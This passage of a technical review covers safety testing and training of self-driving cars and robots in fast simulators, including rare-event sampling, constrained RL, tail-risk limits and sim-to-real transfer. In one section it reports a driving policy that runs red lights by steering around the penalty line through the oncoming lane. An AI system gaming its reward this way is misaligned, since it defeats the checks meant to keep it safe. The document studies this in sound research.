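Long episodes cause another difficulty when the developer alters the odds at every step, because an episode's weight is then a product with one factor per step. If the factors range from 0.99 to 1.01, the weight of a 1,000-step episode can be anywhere from 0.00004 to 21,000, and a few episodes may largely determine the result. Liu and Feng say in their preprint that this is why most earlier methods could handle only short driving scenes with few other vehicles. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event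 Estimation* (2022) adds that the possible sequences of events are too complex to describe with a simple distribution.

In their main experiment, Feng and colleagues kept the weights under control by altering the traffic only at critical moments, when a neural network set the probability that one of the other cars would make a dangerous manoeuvre. Most of the time, the other cars behaved as in recorded human driving, so the factor was 1.

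On a two-lane road, a simulated self-driving car crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million 400-metre trips in natural traffic and in 3.21 of every thousand in the altered traffic. After weighting, the two estimates agreed. Reaching a 30% margin of error took 190 million trips in natural traffic and about 91,000 in the altered traffic, or 2,100 times fewer.

The natural-traffic figure follows from the basic formula. A 30% margin at 90% confidence requires about 30 crashes, and 30 divided by the crash rate is 190 million. Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the altered traffic, so the saving might have been 20,000-fold if every crash had carried the same weight. Because the weights were unequal, the actual saving was about a tenth of that.

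Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks while simulated vehicles surrounded it. They reached the same margin after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, and calculated that natural traffic would have required more than 20 million. The experiments show that altering the odds can make rare failures measurable, but the researchers trained only the traffic and left training a safer car to future work.

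### Letting an adversary look for accidents

In adversarial search, a developer decides what an adversary may change and what counts as harm, and an algorithm looks for changes that lead to harm. The developer does not have to describe each hazard in advance. In Feng and colleagues' motorway experiment, three cars learned to box in the self-driving car from different sides until it crashed. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) searched for failures of a commercial system in a scene where a truck cuts in. One search method produced nine collisions and ten near misses in 300 runs.

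In a simulated kitchen, an adversary could move a jar towards the edge of the worktop, make a handle slippery or light a burner while the robot's arm is above it. It could find combinations the developer had not considered, but only within the physics the simulator models, so it could not find a grease fire in a simulator without heat.

A car can also train on the scenarios that such a search finds. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) compared several ways of choosing training scenarios for a self-driving car.

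| Training scenarios | Crash rate | Share of route completed | Steps until crash rate fell below 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed traffic | 18.7% | 73.7% | not reached |
| Adversarial | 16.0% | 75.7% | 950,000 |
| Adversarial but solvable | 14.8% | 77.8% | 693,000 |
| Solvable, selected for learnability | 11.8% | 79.3% | 564,000 |

The car that trained on selected scenarios crashed least and also completed the largest share of its routes, so it did not avoid crashes simply by stopping. The differences between the middle rows are within the variation the paper reports, but the gap between the first and last rows is clearly larger than that variation. Leaving out impossible scenarios makes sense, because a car can't learn to avoid a crash that happens whatever it does.

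More danger in training does not always help. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) trained copies of one policy further on three mixes of traffic and tested each in the same scene. The policy trained in the densest traffic, with the smallest safety margins, squeezed into a narrow gap and collided. Another avoided the conflict but swerved off the road. The third slowed down early and finished safely. The paper does not attribute these outcomes to any single feature of the traffic, and one scene is not enough to rank the three mixes.

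### A trillion steps of simple driving

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for fast simulation. Its simulator, Gigaflow, represents vehicles as rectangles on an almost flat map. It checks whether rectangles collide but does not compute what a collision does to them, and it renders no camera images. On one machine with eight GPUs, it ran 38,400 copies of the world, each with up to 150 road users, and trained on about 1.2 million steps per second. Each step simulates 0.3 seconds of one road user's movement. A full training run took less than ten days and covered a trillion steps, or 1.6 billion km.

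The cars learned by self-play, with the same network controlling every road user. Nobody scripted scenarios or supplied examples of human driving. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), whose *TerraZero* is a later simulator of similar speed, describe self-play as an automatic curriculum in which the traffic improves along with the policy, so the encounters become harder.

Some skills needed an enormous number of steps. In one test, cars from several lanes had to merge into a single lane to pass an obstruction. After 10 billion steps of training, cars in the far left lane still sometimes failed, but after 100 billion, every car got through. Gigaflow produces 100 billion steps in about a day, while a simulator running 24 steps per second would need 132 years.

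Even so, the researchers introduced some danger deliberately. They made as many as 5% of the road users occasionally blind to other vehicles and had as many as 10% brake sharply at random moments. They also varied how much weight each simulated driver gave to avoiding collisions and obeying red lights. These changes are a form of hazard seeding, although they specify bad drivers instead of particular accidents.

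Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also encountered the curse of rarity. As training went on, uneventful driving dominated the data but contributed almost nothing to the gradients. They therefore discarded the roughly 80% of steps whose outcomes differed little from the network's predictions. This raised training speed from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps per second and seemed to make the policy more robust.

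In a long simulated test with safety-minded drivers, the trained policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. At that rate, even Gigaflow, which simulates 7.2 million km an hour, would produce only two or three incidents an hour. Training traffic is rougher and produces more, but a good policy still has few failures of its own to learn from. Bugs once too rare to notice also began to dominate the remaining incidents. Some cars were counted as leaving the road because of gaps in the map less than a millimetre wide, and the team had to watch recordings of incidents to find such errors.

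The policy also did well on tests that other groups had built from recorded traffic. In 44,097 scenarios based on Waymo's data, it had 187 collisions, and the researchers judged only five of them to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. All of these tests were run in simulation.

A simple simulator suits driving because a crash depends mainly on geometry. A car can learn to keep its distance in a simulator that represents vehicles as rectangles and treats any overlap as a crash.

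### What more driving did not fix

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar method with a single GPU and a map of Tartu in Estonia. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on far less simulated driving. Their policies scored far below Gigaflow's on the CARLA driving benchmark, which is not surprising at this smaller scale, but several of the failures had other causes.

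Two types of network trained for the same length of time. One experienced 630 years of driving and the other, a slower Transformer, only 57. Yet the Transformer had 60 to 88% fewer collisions with other vehicles in the three sets of CARLA tests, and it completed more of its routes. The number of steps alone is therefore a poor predictor of safety, although experience may still matter, since the networks differed.

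The Transformer also learned to run red lights without being penalised. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised cars for crossing it. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected, the car drove around the line through the oncoming lane. More training would not necessarily remove this behaviour, because the simulator does not penalise it. Sisask and colleagues propose an additional penalty for driving through the junction itself. They were puzzled that Gigaflow had very few violations even though it seemed to model lights in much the same way.

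Physical accuracy mattered too, even for such simple vehicles. In early experiments, cars took sharp bends at speeds impossible on a real road, so the researchers added a limit on tyre friction. They also varied each car's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10%, without including the values in the policy's input. Without this variation, the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where vehicle motion is more complex. Both changes are simple calculations that a fast simulator can easily include.

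*SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained by self-play may drive unlike humans and fail to coordinate with them safely. For example, the Tartu policy stopped for only 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crossing, though nothing in its reward required it to stop.

*Pictura* (2026) notes that the cars in Gigaflow receive exact information about their surroundings, which on-board sensors can rarely supply, and that simulators with realistic camera views can run far fewer copies. A kitchen robot that relies on a camera faces the same limit, so MS-HAB's 36 chance encounters a day are a more realistic guide than the fast simulator's 8,640.

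## Keeping a safety limit when thousands of environments run at once

A fast simulator can expose a robot to many hazards, but the learning algorithm also needs a measure of how much harm the current policy causes. In a constrained Markov decision process, the safety limit applies to the total cost of an episode. GPU-parallel training usually updates the policy long before any episode ends, so the total to compare with the limit is missing or out of date. Researchers have largely solved this problem for limits on average cost, but the solution does not extend to limits on the worst episodes, which matter more for rare, severe accidents.

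### Updating before the episode ends

Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, trained simulated robots to reach a series of goals on a floor with eight circular hazards. The limit was 25 steps inside a hazard per episode of 1,000 steps. By default they ran 2,000 environments and updated the policy after 10 steps in each, or 20,000 steps in total. Waiting for complete episodes would have taken 2 million steps per update.

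If all the environments start together, none finishes an episode before the hundredth update. In runs with ordinary resets, Lim and Yoo reused the cost of the last completed episodes until new ones finished. Each run lasted 500 updates, so they got a new cost figure only about five times.

Even a new episode cost doesn't measure any single policy, because the episode contains ten steps from each of the last 100 policies. Suppose a kitchen robot learns at update 60 to keep its arm away from the flame. The episode cost at update 100 still includes burns from before update 60, so the algorithm restricts a policy that is already safe. It is worse if the policy becomes unsafe just after an episode ends, because the algorithm may then rely on the old, low cost for the next 100 updates.

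Short rollouts also distort what the network learns about the task. Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025), in *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the first update uses only the opening steps of the episode, the next update only the steps after those, and so on until all the environments reset. In the kitchen, one update might contain only robots approaching the hob and a later one only robots putting down the box. By the time training returns to the approach, the network may have forgotten part of it. In a simple test task, PPO's performance fell as the researchers lengthened the episodes while keeping the rollouts short, but it stayed high when they started the environments at different points of the episode. Random starting positions also put the environments out of step, but they helped much less.

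### Adding up pieces of an episode

Bharthulwar and colleagues call their remedy staggered resets. Lim and Yoo use it to estimate cost as well, in the following steps.

1. They divide the environments into groups, one for each stretch of the episode. Episodes of 1,000 steps and rollouts of 10 give 100 groups, with 20 environments in each if there are 2,000 in total.
2. They offset the groups, so that one starts at the beginning of the episode, the next 10 steps later, and so on.
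3. They run the current policy for 10 steps in every environment. Together, the groups cover the whole episode.
4. They average the cost within each group and add up the averages.
5. They add a margin for error, compare the result with the limit and update the policy.
6. They reset the group that has reached the end of its episode and repeat from step 3.

If an episode ends early, its environment stays frozen until its group resets. This wastes some computation but keeps the arrays on the processor at a fixed size.

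Without discounting of later costs, the estimate in step 4 is

Ĵ = Σₘ (1/Eₘ) Σₑ Σₖ cₑₖ

where m runs over the groups, Eₘ is the number of environments in group m, and cₑₖ is the cost in environment e at step k of the rollout. Suppose an episode has only 40 steps, and eight environments form four groups of two:

| Part of the episode | Cost in one environment | Cost in the other | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
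| Steps 1–10 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Steps 11–20 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Steps 21–30 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Steps 31–40 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

The estimated cost of an episode is 1 + 5 + 9 + 5 = 20. The algorithm gets this estimate without waiting for an episode to finish, and every cost in the sum comes from the current policy.

Earlier policies still affect the estimate, because the current rollouts begin in the states where those policies left the environments. If an earlier policy left jars at the edge of the worktop, the current one may knock them off and incur a cost for it.

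### A margin for error

An estimate from a limited number of environments can be too low by chance. Lim and Yoo therefore tighten the limit d and require

Ĵ + β + ε ≤ d

Here β allows for sampling error and ε for the states inherited from earlier policies. To calculate ε, they train a small network to estimate how much more or less often the current policy would reach each starting state by itself. The sampling term comes from a standard statistical bound:

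β = √(2S² ln(2/δ)/E) + 7R ln(2/δ)/(3(E − 1))

E is the number of environments, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails (0.05 in the experiments). Multiplying each environment's rollout cost by the number of groups gives a rough estimate of the episode cost. S² is the variance of these estimates, and R is the largest value they can take.

Suppose the robot spends all ten steps inside a hazard in 2.5% of rollouts and avoids hazards in the rest. Ĵ is then 25, exactly the limit, and R is 1,000. With 2,000 environments, β is about 14, so the algorithm treats the cost as about 39 and pushes the policy to become much safer than the limit requires. With 8,000 environments, β falls to about 6. Besides exposing the robot to more hazards, high throughput therefore lets the algorithm measure the cost more precisely, so the robot gives up less reward to stay within the limit.

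If ε covers the effect of inherited states, the true average cost is within the limit with at least 95% probability. In practice, a trained network supplies ε, and its errors can weaken the guarantee.

### Results against a limit of 25

The table shows results for a simple rolling robot, averaged over eight runs. Lim and Yoo trained it with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm that makes small updates, each chosen to keep the estimated cost within the limit.

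| Resets | Margin for error | Environments | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 2,000 | 15.1 | 55.5 |
| Staggered | no | 2,000 | 14.6 | 27.1 |
| Staggered | yes | 2,000 | 7.6 | 13.9 |
| Staggered | no | 8,000 | 21.2 | 27.0 |
| Staggered | yes | 8,000 | 18.8 | 21.2 |

With ordinary resets, the cost was more than twice the limit. Staggered resets and the new estimate together produced the largest improvement, halving the cost with almost no loss of reward. The cost was still slightly above the limit until the margin was added. Nearly all of the margin's effect came from the sampling term, β. With 8,000 environments, β alone lowered the cost from 27.0 to 22.7, while ε alone left it unchanged.

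The margin halved the reward with 2,000 environments but reduced it by only about a tenth with 8,000. With 32,000 environments, the reward was 23.8 without the margin and 23.4 with it. For the same total number of steps, using more environments gave a higher reward than using longer rollouts, because β depends on the number of environments. The reward was 18.8 with 8,000 environments and rollouts of 10 steps, compared with 16.4 with 2,000 environments and rollouts of 40.

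Lim and Yoo also tried estimating the cost with a critic, a network that predicts future costs, but this kept the cost within the limit less reliably. With 8,000 environments and the margin applied, the cost was 26.9, probably because β does not account for the critic's errors.

Conventional training on complete episodes earned more reward from the same number of steps, but the parallel version with 8,000 environments reached a similar reward in much less time and stayed closer to the safety limit.

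### When the limit is very small

A robot that crosses hazard circles on the floor commits safety violations all the time. A hob that is lit in only one episode out of 10,000 is much harder to handle, because an update with 2,000 environments contains only as much experience as 20 full episodes. The estimated violation rate would be zero in almost every update, however recklessly the robot behaves when the hob is lit.

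The margin does not solve this. Suppose each fire counts as 1 and a rollout can contain at most one fire. If no fires occur, S is 0 and R is 100, so β is 0.43. Under the tightened rule, even a robot that never starts a fire could not meet a limit below 0.43 fires per episode. Reducing β to 0.001 would take about 860,000 environments. The bound is cautious, but the simpler rule, that N episodes without a fire only show that the rate is below about 3/N, would still require 300,000.

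The problem becomes manageable if the developer lights the hob in every training episode and limits fires to, say, one in ten episodes. β then falls below that limit with about 8,600 environments, while a limit of one in a hundred would need 86,000. The algorithm can therefore enforce a fairly coarse limit during training on a hazard that the developer has made common, but a strict limit needs a separate test after training.

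### What a million steps per second revealed

Most research on safe reinforcement learning has used far slower simulators. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended OpenAI's Safety Gym with more robots, speed limits, more realistic camera-based tasks and a library of 16 algorithms. Most of the tasks run on a CPU. A separate set with two robot hands runs on GPUs through Isaac Gym, but Lim and Yoo note that its episodes are short, so the problem of missing episode costs hardly arises.

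Tomilin and colleagues compared their CRAX benchmark with Safety-Gymnasium on the same machine. Safety-Gymnasium was faster with few environments, but it peaked at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second, depending on the task, and ran out of memory beyond 256 environments. CRAX reached about 340,000 steps per second on the humanoid task and about 1 million on the other two, or 25 to 180 times Safety-Gymnasium's peak. Their whole evaluation took two weeks on one graphics card, and they estimate that it would have taken almost a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

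CRAX also uses short rollouts of eight steps. Several of its algorithms avoid waiting for complete episodes by dividing the limit by the episode length, which turns 25 per 1,000 steps into 0.025 per step. *ECO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of humanoid walking, uses both a limit on the total, which it considers suitable for energy use, and a limit on the per-step average, which it considers suitable for style of movement, such as symmetry. For harm, the two limits can give different results when episodes end early. A robot that falls after 100 steps with a cost of 10 is within a total limit of 25, but its average of 0.1 per step is four times the limit of 0.025. A per-step average also represents the whole episode only if the batch covers all parts of it, so it does not replace staggering.

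Tomilin and colleagues tested seven methods of safe learning, plus ordinary PPO, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty.

| Method | How it treats cost | Best safe reward (of 24) | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | Raises a penalty while the cost is too high | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each update so that the expected cost stays within the limit | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and lowering cost | 3 | 58% |
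| PPOLag | Adjusts a Lagrange multiplier | 2 | 96% |
| PPOPID | Adjusts the multiplier with a controller that reduces overshoot | 1 | 79% |
| PPOCost | Subtracts the cost from the reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPOSauté | Shows the policy how much of the cost limit is left | 1 | 25% |
| PPO | Ignores cost | 2 | 12% |

No method was best on every task. FOCOPS did well at navigation but hardly learned to walk, and the plain Lagrange multiplier usually kept within the limit but earned a low reward. The ranking also depends on tuning. On a block-pushing task, three methods earned rewards between 25 and 34 until a smaller limit on how far PPO can change the policy in one update raised them to about 81, well above FOCOPS's reward.

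Adding safety to an already trained policy had mixed results. Tomilin and colleagues first trained a policy with PPO, ignoring cost, and then continued training it with a safe method. On the hardest version of a reaching task, every method they tested except FOCOPS ended above the safety limit. The same procedure helped on a walking task with hazards along the path, because policies trained safely from the start had been too cautious.

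Learning from camera images was the hardest case. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a useful policy from images, not even PPO, which had no safety limit. On the other three, every method earned less reward than with direct position and distance readings, and the cost limit was harder to meet. A kitchen robot with a camera is closer to these tests than to the ones in the table.

CRAX is fast enough that Tomilin and colleagues could also check how many repeat runs a fair comparison needs. Training depends on random numbers, so two runs of the same method can end with very different policies. They trained every method 20 times on the easiest level of each task and calculated how uncertain the average result would be with fewer runs. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the average with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. They chose ten runs, which left about ±5%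 on the easiest tasks and ±30% on the hardest. On two of the tasks, three runs happened to give similar results, which made the average look more certain than it did with 20.

### What an average leaves out

All of these results concern average cost. A robot that burns the box whenever the hob is lit can still satisfy an average limit if lit hobs are rare enough. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give an example in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, using the usual limit of 25. A policy incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its average cost is 10, well within the limit, even though the cost in those 10 episodes is four times the limit.

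Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst episodes, where the developer chooses a share α of episodes to count as the worst. For α = 0.1, the policy in the example has a CVaR of 100 and fails. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use an equivalent formula:

CVaR_α = min over η of { η + (1/α) E[max(C − η, 0)] }

C is the cost of an episode and η is a threshold. The formula multiplies the average excess above η by 1/α, adds η, and takes the lowest result across all thresholds. With η = 0, the example gives 0 + 10 × 10 = 100, and no other threshold gives less. Notation varies between papers. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), which trains a robot under a CVaR limit, uses α for the share of episodes left out, so the worst tenth corresponds to α = 0.9.

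The choice of α matters greatly for rare hazards. Suppose a fire costs 100 and happens in a share p of episodes, while all other episodes cost nothing. CVaR is then 100 if p is at least α, and 100p/α if p is smaller. With one fire in 10,000 episodes, the worst tenth (α = 0.1) averages only 0.1, because 999 out of 1,000 episodes in that tenth are harmless. A CVaR limit of 25 on the worst tenth would therefore accept this policy, just as a limit on average cost would. To reject it, the developer would have to choose a much smaller α, such as 0.0001, or make the hazard more common in training.

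### Attempts to control the worst episodes

Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and ran each trained policy for 100 episodes. Across the policies, the average safety cost of the ten worst episodes was 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Most policies' average cost over all episodes also exceeded the limit, so the average was enough to show they were unsafe. CPO is the clearest case of an average hiding the problem, since its cost on one task averaged 19 over all episodes but 139 over the worst ten.

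The researchers then tried methods meant to prevent high-cost episodes, such as basing the Lagrange multiplier on CVaR or including the remaining cost budget in the policy's input. None worked on the navigation tasks. As the pressure to reduce cost increased, the reward fell towards zero, while the worst tenth of episodes still had costs above about 130.

Results were much better for walking and running robots with a speed limit. Several methods kept even the worst tenth within the limit while earning a useful reward. The researchers sometimes got the same result from average-cost algorithms by training them with a limit of 5 or 10 instead of 25, though they tried each setting only once. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that controlling the tail depends on whether a policy can often be safe and successful in the same episode. A robot can run a little slower and still make good progress, but one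 surrounded by hazards may have no safe route it can reliably follow.

Their evidence for this is limited. Methods succeeded only on walking or running tasks and failed only on navigation tasks, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible. Most results come from three runs, which the CRAX data show is too few to be reliable. Training lasted at most about 1 million steps, compared with 500 million in CRAX. Tomilin and colleagues measured only average cost, so it is unclear whether much longer training would also improve the worst episodes.

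Tangri and Calliess set a slightly different limit, allowing at most 2% of episodes to exceed a given cost. An algorithm can enforce this by counting the episodes that exceed it or by limiting the average cost of the worst 2% (the CVaR). Both approaches learn mainly from the few bad episodes. The relative error of the CVaR estimate is proportional to 1/√(αN), where α is the fraction of episodes counted as worst and N is the total number of episodes, as it is for rare hazards. For the same precision, a limit on the worst 1 in 10,000 needs 200 times as many episodes as one on the worst 2%.

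Their own method, Canary, uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of all the episode costs. Cantelli's inequality states that the probability of reaching a cost ℓ above the mean is at most

σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²)

whatever the distribution looks like. For a probability of 2%, the mean has to stay at least seven standard deviations below ℓ. The researchers trained each method 30 times in three GPU-based environments. The table gives the share of runs that kept the 2% limit.

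| Method | Walking on a limited battery | Navigation | Icy lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 100% | 87% | 87% |
| CVaR limit with CPO | 0% | 87% | 53% |
| CVaR limit with PPO | 3% | 47% | 0% |
| Counting violations with CPO | 0% | 0% | 7% |

Canary was the most reliable but gave up a lot of reward. In the navigation task it earned 4.0, compared with 6.4 for the CVaR version of CPO and 69 for PPO without a limit. Its estimates are stable only if the share of episodes with any cost is larger than the share allowed to exceed the limit, here 2%. Battery use easily meets this condition, but a hob lit in one episode out of 10,000 does not.

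Another way to deal with scarce data is to assume a shape for the distribution of costs, but the resulting estimates can be badly wrong. Tangri and Calliess calculated that a bell curve with the same mean and variance would have underestimated the violation rate in the battery task by a factor of about 2 million. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses extreme value theory, which estimates the far end of a distribution from less extreme results. That seems reasonable for spills, since small ones may indicate how often large ones occur, but it is less promising for a fire that either starts or does not. *BCPPO* (2026) keeps the average limit and trains several cost predictors on different samples of the data. It then penalises actions for which their predictions differ. This may discourage the robot from entering poorly explored situations, although the difference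 is not itself a probability of harm.

### Why the pieces do not add up for the tail

A CVaR limit brings back the problem of short rollouts. Lim and Yoo can combine costs from different environments into one episode because averages add up, but CVaR also depends on which costs occur in the same episode. Suppose an episode has four parts, each with a 10% chance of an accident that costs 25. If all four accidents always happen in the same episodes, one episode in ten costs 100, and the CVaR over the worst tenth of episodes is 100. If no two ever happen in the same episode, four episodes in ten cost 25, and the CVaR is 25. The average cost is 10 in both cases, and staggered groups would give the same costs for each part, so only complete episodes can distinguish the two cases.

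With 2,000 staggered environments, 20 episodes finish at every update, but each contains the actions of 100 different policies. To measure a single policy's worst outcomes, the developer has to stop updating it and run full episodes. A simulator that runs 1 million steps per second can complete a million episodes of 1,000 steps in about 17 minutes, which provides 100 examples of the worst 1 in 10,000. At the 24 steps per second of OmniGibson's apartment, the same test would take 16 months.

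## Whether more physical detail improves behaviour on real robots

Every safety measurement so far came from a simulator, so a robot that stays within its safety limit there may still be dangerous in a real kitchen. Few researchers have varied a simulator's level of detail and then tested the trained policies on real robots, and their results seem to conflict. A four-legged robot navigated better after training without leg physics, and a robotic fish learned to swim in very crude simulated water, but robot arms did better after training with more realistic images and physics. Separating the tasks by how much they depend on contact resolves much of the conflict.

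### A walking robot trained without legs

Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Sim2Real*, trained policies to guide four-legged robots through unfamiliar buildings. The policy receives a depth image and the position of a goal. Once a second, it chooses how fast the robot should move forwards, move sideways and turn. The researchers trained it in both Habitat and iGibson, with two levels of detail:

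- In kinematic training, the simulator moves the robot straight to where the command would take it. If the robot would hit something there, it stays put.
- In dynamic training, a walking controller turns the command into forces at the leg joints, and the physics engine computes the movement and contacts of the legs 240 times a second.

The researchers then tested the policies on Spot, a Boston Dynamics robot, in an office lobby that was not in the training data. Each type of training produced three policies, and each policy attempted five routes. Spot's built-in collision avoidance stopped it about 10 cm from obstacles, so the researchers counted how often it came within 20 cm of one.

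| Training | Successful runs | Commands per run | Near-collisions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat, dynamic | 6 of 15 | 107.9 | 41.2 |
| iGibson, dynamic | 10 of 15 | 76.8 | 12.9 |
| Habitat, kinematic | 15 of 15 | 26.4 | 3.1 |
| iGibson, kinematic | 15 of 15 | 33.1 | 4.5 |
| Habitat, kinematic with motion errors | 15 of 15 | 22.7 | 2.8 |

(The paper prints 67.7% for iGibson's dynamic policies, but 10 of 15 is 66.7%.)

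The dynamic policies often got stuck beside obstacles, which lengthened their runs and gave them more time for near-collisions. The difference is smaller when near-collisions are counted per command. Habitat's dynamic policies had 0.38 and iGibson's had 0.17, compared with 0.12 to 0.14 for the two basic kinematic versions.

For the last row, the researchers measured how far Spot's real speed differed from the commanded speed and added similar errors to the kinematic simulator. Spot then took more direct routes and had fewer near-collisions per run. Truong and colleagues say Spot also learned to take fewer risks by training with these errors. But near-collisions per command stayed at 0.12, so the count per run may have fallen only because the runs were shorter.

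### Too few steps or the wrong physics

The first of Truong and colleagues' two explanations is speed. In a longer comparison, the kinematic simulator produced about 500 million steps in three days, while the dynamic one produced about 50 million in seven. The kinematic policy's success rate was 12 percentage points higher even when both policies were tested with simulated legs. If speed were the whole explanation, a faster dynamic simulator would solve the problem.

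The second explanation is overfitting, or learning habits that only work with one simulator's physics. A policy trained with simulated legs in Habitat for the A1, a smaller robot, reached 49.8% of its goals there but only 22.3% in iGibson, although both simulators use the same physics engine. The dynamic policies moved Spot slowly, which Truong and colleagues attribute partly to the simulated robot becoming unstable at high speed, unlike the real one. Further training in the same simulator would probably reinforce that habit.

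The robot tests do not show how much each explanation contributed. To separate them, the researchers would have needed to test a kinematic policy trained for only 50 million steps, or a dynamic one trained for 500 million.

The first explanation has become weaker for leg physics since 2022. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey, describes how Rudin and colleagues used thousands of parallel simulated copies to train a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes, and the policy worked on hardware. Speed is still a problem for fluids and cloth. The second explanation implies that simulators need better physics. In 2019, Hwangbo and colleagues, also cited in the survey, replaced a simulator's formula for the robot's motors with a learned network, and policies trained in that simulator worked on the real robot without further training.

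Kinematic training worked because Spot already had a good walking controller, so the policy only had to choose where to go. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that tasks such as walking or handling objects with fingers need a detailed simulator. For example, kinematic training could teach a kitchen robot to keep away from a toddler, but not how hard to grip a wet glass.

### A fish trained in crude water

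Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, trained a robotic fish with a soft tail and a single motor. Their simulator calculates the force of the water only from how fast each part of the fish is moving at that moment. It does not keep track of the water itself, so the fish leaves no wake. In this model, thrust depends on the tail's speed v:

v = A × 2πf, thrust ∝ v²

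Here A is the size of the stroke and f is its frequency. A 20° stroke at 1.3 beats per second produces the same simulated thrust as a 2.6° stroke at 10 beats per second. Real fish get much of their thrust from swirls of water that large strokes create. When a policy controlled the simulated motor directly, it learned a fast flutter. This earned reward in simulation, but nobody had checked it against real water.

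The researchers prevented this by limiting the controller. The policy sets the frequency, size and shape of the stroke, and a rhythm generator converts these settings into motor commands that cannot exceed a maximum frequency. They set the maximum at 4 because they had fitted the water model to measurements of the real fish between 1 and 4 beats per second. In simulation, 97% of the power in the tail's movement fell below this frequency with the rhythm generator, compared with 44% under direct control.

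In an outdoor pool, the fish came within 5 cm of 11 of 22 stationary targets without further training. It came within 20 cm of the target in seven of eight trials in which the researchers disturbed it, for example by prodding it with a stick. It did this even though the simulated motor had been far stronger and quicker to respond than the real one.

Maloney and colleagues credit the limit on the controller, arguing that a simulator has to be accurate only for movements the controller can produce. But they never ran a policy without the limit on the real fish, so nobody knows whether the flutter would have failed. The real fish also strayed outside the tested range more than the simulated one, partly because the researchers had accidentally set the maximum to 6 beats per second. The real fish missed half of its stationary targets by more than 5 cm, so the crude model was good enough for basic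 swimming but not for reliable precision.

A similar limit could make a kitchen robot safer. If engineers have checked their soup simulation only at slow pouring speeds, they can stop the robot from pouring any faster. This would also rule out some sudden movements that are dangerous for reasons the simulation doesn't include. But the robot might then be too slow to catch a jar that is about to fall.

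### Ten thousand trials with robot arms

The largest set of real trials supports adding physical detail. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran more than 10,000 trials of vision-language-action models (VLAs) on a two-armed robot. The policies learned five tasks, such as stacking bowls and placing a cup on a coaster, by imitating 100 simulated demonstrations of each, and never trained on real data.

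To compare levels of detail, the researchers trained policies with four versions of the simulator. They tested the policies from each version in 1,560 real trials with varied backgrounds, lighting and objects. The totals below cover all five tasks.

| Rendering | Physics | Successful trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Normal | 598 | 38% |
| Medium | Normal | 453 | 29% |
| Low | Normal | 235 | 15% |
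| High | Distorted | 485 | 31% |

Better rendering helped most. The medium level adds ray tracing, and the high level traces more rays and removes noise from the image. Going from low to medium raised success by 14 points, and going to high added another 9. Jin and colleagues call the second gain marginal, but it was large for the cup task, which accounted for almost two thirds of the additional successes.

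Normal physics also helped, but the comparison is of little use in choosing between a simple simulator and a detailed one. The distorted version, which the researchers describe as a stress test, cut gravity to about a 200th of its real strength and friction from 0.5 to 0.001, so objects were almost weightless and far more slippery than ice. But objects in a simplified simulator such as Habitat still fall at the right speed. The experiment also did not include anything more detailed than ordinary rigid-body physics.

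A loss of only 7 points is surprisingly small for physics this wrong. One likely reason is that the policies copied demonstrations, whereas reinforcement learning would have searched for behaviours that work only in the distorted simulation. Jin and colleagues used reinforcement learning in a separate experiment, where it raised average real-world success from 5.6% to 33.4%, but they did not combine it with distorted physics.

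Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, suggest the opposite ranking for a robot that pushes a T-shaped block, with accurate physics possibly mattering more than realistic images. When trained on 50 real demonstrations alone, the robot succeeded in 10 of 20 real trials, and when simulated demonstrations were added, it succeeded in 19. However, they compared different kinds of error using a second simulator in place of the real world, so their ranking does not come from a real robot.

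The mixed training data may explain much of the disagreement. A policy trained partly on real demonstrations can learn what the real scene looks like, while the policies of Jin and colleagues learned only from simulated images. Wei and colleagues found that perfectly realistic simulated images made performance worse. The best policies had learned to tell simulation from reality and to push differently in each, which they could no longer do when the images matched.

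*Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity Enables Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Ultrasound Scanning* (2026) tested policies on a real robot that scanned an artificial body part. How well a policy worked depended partly on whether the simulated image changed like a real one when the probe moved. Neither the realism of single images nor success in simulation was enough to predict how well it would work.

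### Varying the physics at random

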